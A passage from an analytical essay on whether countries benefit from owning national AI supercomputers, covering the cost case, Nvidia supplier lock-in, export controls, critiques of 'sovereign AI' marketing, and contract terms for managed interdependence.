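The claim that a supercomputer beats other public spending has the weakest support of the four. An evaluation quoted by the Council of the EU judged EuroHPC "particularly effective" at providing infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and public bodies access to it. That is evidence that the programme delivered machines and access, but not that the same money would have done less for schools, hospitals or the electricity grid. Luxembourg's government said in its bill that it expected the project to make companies more competitive and attract skilled workers, but its case for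 the project put no number on either benefit. Such benefits are hard to forecast precisely, but a government could still say in advance what result would count as a failure.

Failure is easier to spot and less expensive in smaller projects. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared cluster for African researchers with an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, according to CNAS. It aims for about 100 users in the first year and 300 across at least five institutions by the third. If it reaches only 50, the shortfall will be clear, and relatively little money will have been lost.

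### When owning makes sense

Steady demand is the clearest reason for a country to own an AI supercomputer. Denmark's weather service has a multi-year agreement to develop forecasting models on Gefion, as described in the Danish Centre for AI Innovation's *DMI to use Gefion supercomputer in multi-year agreement*. A few customers like that can keep a country's own machine busy enough to make owning better than renting. But a single agency with steady needs can sign a long contract, as the weather service did, without owning a machine.

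Protecting sensitive data is another good reason to build a national machine, and it was a large part of Luxembourg's case. The government argued that a leak of training data would be disastrous and that having its own machine would let it process the data at home. But a national machine is not automatically secure enough. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2024) described the shared cluster it planned for Gefion's users in 2025 as fit for non-sensitive projects. Renting can also keep data in the country, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon now sell clouds with local hosting, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). Whether a foreign government could still reach that data depends on the law as well as the technology.

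A country can also benefit from owning a supercomputer when rented capacity is scarce or expensive. An owner can decide whose work runs first, and IZUM reserves part of Vega partly for urgent work of national importance. But buying is a slow response to a sudden shortage. EuroHPC accepted Luxembourg's proposal in December 2024 and announced the signed contract 19 months later. The official told the Chambre des Députés in 2025 that demand for chips far exceeded what manufacturers could produce, which affects buyers as well as renters.

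A country could own some of its computing capacity and rent or share the rest. If its users always need at least 300 GPUs and occasionally need 1,000, it could own 300, which would be busy nearly all the time, and rent or share the others when needed. Mishra and Strier recommended something close to this in 2021. The chipmaker would get a much smaller order than if the country bought enough GPUs for its busiest month.

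## Does buying the chips give a country control, and who holds it?

Even a supercomputer that is worth its cost can leave a country dependent on the company that supplied it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and Aalto University, divide control over AI compute into three levels:

1. where the compute is
2. which country the data centres' owners come from
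3. which country the chip suppliers come from

Denmark's Gefion supercomputer is in Denmark and Danish-owned, but its GPUs come from Nvidia, an American company. The Danish operator decides who uses the machine and what runs on it, so the American supply matters mainly when the operator needs software updates, spare parts, more GPUs or, after about five years, a new machine.

Hawkins and colleagues applied the levels to nine large public cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres). Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and nine of those countries had only hardware suited to inference. Most of the chips were Nvidia's. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI data centres run by their own cloud companies. The census left out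 smaller local providers and was not designed to cover national machines like Gefion, so some countries have more control than it shows.

The levels also leave out software. The French group Thales owns most of S3NS, a French cloud company, but S3NS is built on Google's cloud technology. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, but only staff living in the EU operate it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Amazon's arrangement gives customers less protection from foreign legal demands. S3NS may have a stronger legal position, but it still depends on Google's technology.

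The OECD's Blueprint suggested a looser test, that compute could count as "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic law, which a machine full of American chips can pass. That definition is reasonable for a government worried about who can read its data, but not much use if the concern is where its next chips will come from.

### Where the figure of 34 countries comes from

Strier's claim that all of the world's supercomputing capability is in 34 countries probably comes from the Blueprint, in which the OECD counted 34 economies with at least one machine on the November 2022 Top500 list of supercomputers. Strier co-chaired the group behind the document. ExecutiveBiz paraphrased his claim without giving a source, so this origin is not certain. The similar Oxford figure, 33, is the number of countries where nine cloud companies offer AI chips.

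If this is the source, either Strier or the reporter overstated its findings. Owners choose whether to submit their machines to the Top500, and the list stops at 500, so a country missing from it may still have a supercomputer. The figures were also more than three years old when Strier spoke.

More importantly, the count covers only where the machines are, so a country can join the list without gaining any control over its chip supply. In *NVIDIA Powers Over 400 of the World's 500 Fastest Supercomputers*, Nvidia counts its own technology in 81 percent of the machines on the June 2026 list, so a country that buys a machine to get onto the list will usually be buying American technology.

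### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in usually develops through a series of sensible decisions:

1. A government buys GPUs from one company.
2. Its programmers write software for them. Nvidia's GPUs use a programming platform called CUDA, and AMD's use one called ROCm. Programs written in a common framework such as PyTorch can often move between the two with modest changes, but code tuned closely to CUDA may need rewriting.
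3. The GPUs need very fast connections to work together, and the same company sells those too. Nvidia's networking links 376 of the 500 machines on the June 2026 list.
4. The government signs a support contract. The supplier's engineers fix faults, install updates and get to know the site, so a new supplier would have to start from scratch.
5. Local staff become skilled with one company's tools. Nvidia helps by training them, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.
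6. The machine gets old. The government's code, network and staff all suit the original supplier, so a rival can offer a better price and still lose.

A supplier can charge more when switching to a rival would be expensive for the customer. Suppose a rival offers a replacement machine for $40 million, and switching would cost the government another $6 million in rewritten code, retraining and delays. The existing supplier can then charge almost $46 million for an equivalent machine and keep the customer. If the government had kept its software portable and switching cost only $1 million, the supplier could charge at most about $41 million.

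A seller that expects to earn this premium later may discount the first machine, so the government should bargain hardest before it has bought anything. Lock-in may still be worth the premium to a country with few experienced engineers, because Nvidia's AI factories come as a complete design covering chips, networking, software and energy, and some can be running in as little as 90 days.

### What the Stanford survey shows

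The best broad evidence on these offers is the July 2026 survey by Meinhardt and colleagues. They reviewed the main sovereignty programmes of five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. They found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. They concluded that such offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies selling them.

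The researchers counted a country among the 25 only if it had an Nvidia project that the company or an official partner called an "AI factory". A country with thousands of Nvidia GPUs in an ordinary data centre would not appear. They relied mainly on company announcements, supplemented by news reports. The survey also didn't measure how much it would cost any of the 25 to change supplier. Its conclusion about dependence is a judgement based on how the products work. That judgement seems right to me, but a government can't use it to work out how large its own problem is.

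The survey also found benefits. Many of the programmes keep sensitive data in the country, and some give local developers access to GPUs for the first time. Stanford's institute discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. These ties are less worrying because the survey did not endorse the companies' marketing.

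Smaller companies that sell "sovereign" alternatives have a similar problem. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, offers Australian computing and models but relies on Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues found that every company they reviewed in this group depended on foreign suppliers in some important way.

This criticism applies more to Nvidia's products than to the advice Strier has given since moving to AMD. According to ExecutiveBiz, at the 2026 summit he recommended "open AI factory models", which let a buyer combine technology from several companies.

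### A second supplier under the same government

A company can disrupt a country's computing plans, and so can the company's government. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project on its own initiative, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a sharp blow to Britain's ambitions for sovereign AI. In Kazakhstan, US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed the country's first supercomputer. Nvidia presumably wanted the sale, and a better contract with Nvidia would not have produced an export licence.

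Despite the delay, Kazakhstan had a machine in 103rd place on the November 2025 Top500 list, according to the blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). An AI agent researched and wrote the post, and its human publisher did not fully check the figures. It is unclear from the post whether this was the delayed machine.

Silicon diversity helps with some of these risks and does nothing for others:

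| Problem | Does adding AMD as a second supplier help? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia raises its prices | Yes, if the buyer's software can move |
| Nvidia cannot deliver on time | Sometimes, but both companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC |
| The US government blocks or delays exports | No, because AMD is American too |
| A foreign court demands data | No, because this depends mainly on who operates the machine |

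Strier's advice is therefore good advice for avoiding dependence on a single company. In the remarks ExecutiveBiz reported, he did not claim that a second American supplier would protect anyone from American policy. But a minister who heard only that silicon diversity brings resilience could easily assume that it would.

Mixing suppliers is already common, but the mix is often superficial. AMD (2026) counts its processors in 191 machines on the June list, and 376 machines use Nvidia's networking. Since the list has only 500 machines, at least 67 must contain both. AMD's count includes machines whose only AMD processors are general-purpose ones, and some of those have Nvidia GPUs. A government could buy such a machine, describe it as diverse, and still have all its AI software tied to CUDA.

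For a small country, buying two kinds of GPU also means maintaining two sets of software and having fewer GPUs of each kind. It might do better to buy one kind, keep its code portable, and regularly test it on someone else's machine that uses the other kind. European countries can do this fairly cheaply because they share supercomputers. LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD's GPUs, while several others use Nvidia's.

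To protect itself from American export controls, a country would need chips that the United States does not control. France's SiPearl and Japan's Rapidus are working on domestic chips, but neither yet offers a substitute for Nvidia's or AMD's in a large AI machine. China has its own AI chips, but a country that bought them would exchange some of its dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing. That may still suit a country that wants to be able to play one off against the other.

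### Whose sovereignty is it?

States have had legal ownership without practical control before. Tech Policy Press gives the example of the Ottoman Empire in the nineteenth century, when foreign creditors managed its customs income even though its legal claim to its territory was complete. The example comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argued that sovereignty is several different things and that states often have some without the others.

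Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, use Krasner's categories to criticise the companies that sell "sovereign" AI. They worry that the sellers will come to define the word. They mainly compare the AI sellers to American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Governments granted the oil companies concessions, which gave them exclusive rights to land where there was oil. The state still owned the land, but a foreign company controlled its most valuable resource. Yew and colleagues argue that AI companies are now gaining similar control through technology.

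They acknowledge that the oil companies came to take a resource, whereas the AI companies come to sell one. But they answer that a sale can hide extraction, for instance of a country's data. There is some evidence for this. Meinhardt and colleagues report that countries short of money may trade good national data for access to AI, as Iceland did in a partnership with OpenAI to preserve its language. Iceland may have got a good deal, since it wanted AI models to work in Icelandic. Yew and colleagues recommend tracking how data is used and how much technical knowledge the buyer gains, which would help to settle whether such deals are fair.

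I think the comparison with oil concessions understates chip buyers' freedom to change suppliers and overstates their ability to take control later. An oil concession kept competitors out, whereas a government that buys Nvidia's GPUs can buy AMD's next time, if it can afford to switch. Oil-producing countries could eventually take control of the oil because it was under their land, but a country that seized every GPU within its borders would have machines that become outdated in a few years and no way to make more.

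This critique is about the industry, with Nvidia as a leading example. Its warning about sellers defining sovereignty also applies to Strier, who presents compute as a matter of sovereignty and works for a chipmaker. The oil comparison fits him less well, because he tells buyers to avoid exclusive dependence.

A second critique is that state control of AI can come at citizens' expense. A research lab at the Atlantic Council, the think tank that had published Strier's 2021 article, argued this in 2024, though it too was addressing the wider industry. The lab distinguished a nation from its government. A government with its own supercomputer can use it for medical research, but also to watch its critics. Before the government had its own, a foreign supplier's refusal to help may have been one of the few obstacles to such surveillance.

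National control may also fail groups that do not trust the national government. Yew and colleagues describe how Indigenous nations in Canada have, since 1998, asserted rights to own, control, access and possess their data, partly against the federal government. A federal data centre in Canada would keep that data out of American control without giving those nations any say over it.

Strier's own remarks lend this objection some support. He told the 2026 summit that computing capacity would be central to national security, defence and intelligence, according to ExecutiveBiz. Those are the areas where citizens usually find it hardest to see what their government is doing. The short report of his speech mentions no safeguards, though it may have left them out. The Blueprint is better on ordinary access, because in it the OECD told governments to ask how usage rights might keep universities,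 companies and public bodies from using a country's compute.

The objection is weaker in a country with a working parliament and courts. Because Luxembourg's national supercomputer is a public project, Françoise Kemp could ask ministers who uses it. Amazon would have had no duty to answer her. Public ownership can therefore give citizens more control than renting does, but only if the government has to publish who gets computing time and citizens can challenge its decisions.

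### Why partial control is still worth having

Researchers writing for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, conclude that full independence is economically and technologically infeasible for most nations. They also warn that foreign companies' services can be restricted or withdrawn when international relations change. A government can accept both points and still try to limit the damage a withdrawal would do.

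Brookings (2026) calls its version of this approach "managed interdependence". A country first works out what it depends on at each layer, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. It then picks the problems it can realistically fix, finds more suppliers and partners, and uses technical standards and public purchasing to make systems portable and able to work together. For a national supercomputer, that could mean contract terms like these:

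- Bidders run a sample of the government's own programs, and the government estimates the cost of moving them to a rival's chips before it signs.
- The network follows open standards, so that the next GPUs can come from another company.
- The government holds the encryption keys and can export its data, code and models in formats that other systems can read.
- Software licences last as long as the machine, and other companies are allowed to maintain it.
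- The supplier keeps spare parts in the country and returns the government's money if it cannot get an export licence.

These terms have drawbacks. Portable code may run more slowly than code tuned to one chip, and a supplier may charge more if a customer can easily leave. The terms also bind only the supplier. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, but they could lose.

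A country can reduce that remaining risk by owning enough compute to get through an interruption. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends a deliberately small amount of control over hardware, mainly through pooled computing capacity, that is enough to make dependence "reversible". To decide how much it needs, a government could ask how long its essential services would keep running if its main supplier cut it off tomorrow. A rented foreign service might stop the same day, while a machine at home with local staff and spare parts might last for years. This is probably the best argument for Strier's position, and it fits the continuity plan and possible compute reserve that he and Mishra proposed in 2021 better than it fits his broader call to build supercomputers.

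Small countries may struggle to get good terms alone, because a chipmaker with plenty of other customers can refuse them. Singapore and Rwanda have led work on an AI guide for small states. According to Yew and colleagues, the guide treats sovereignty as something these countries achieve through coalitions that pool their demand and talent. A group of countries buying 30,000 GPUs has a much better chance of getting spare parts, lasting licences and open networking than one country buying 1,000.
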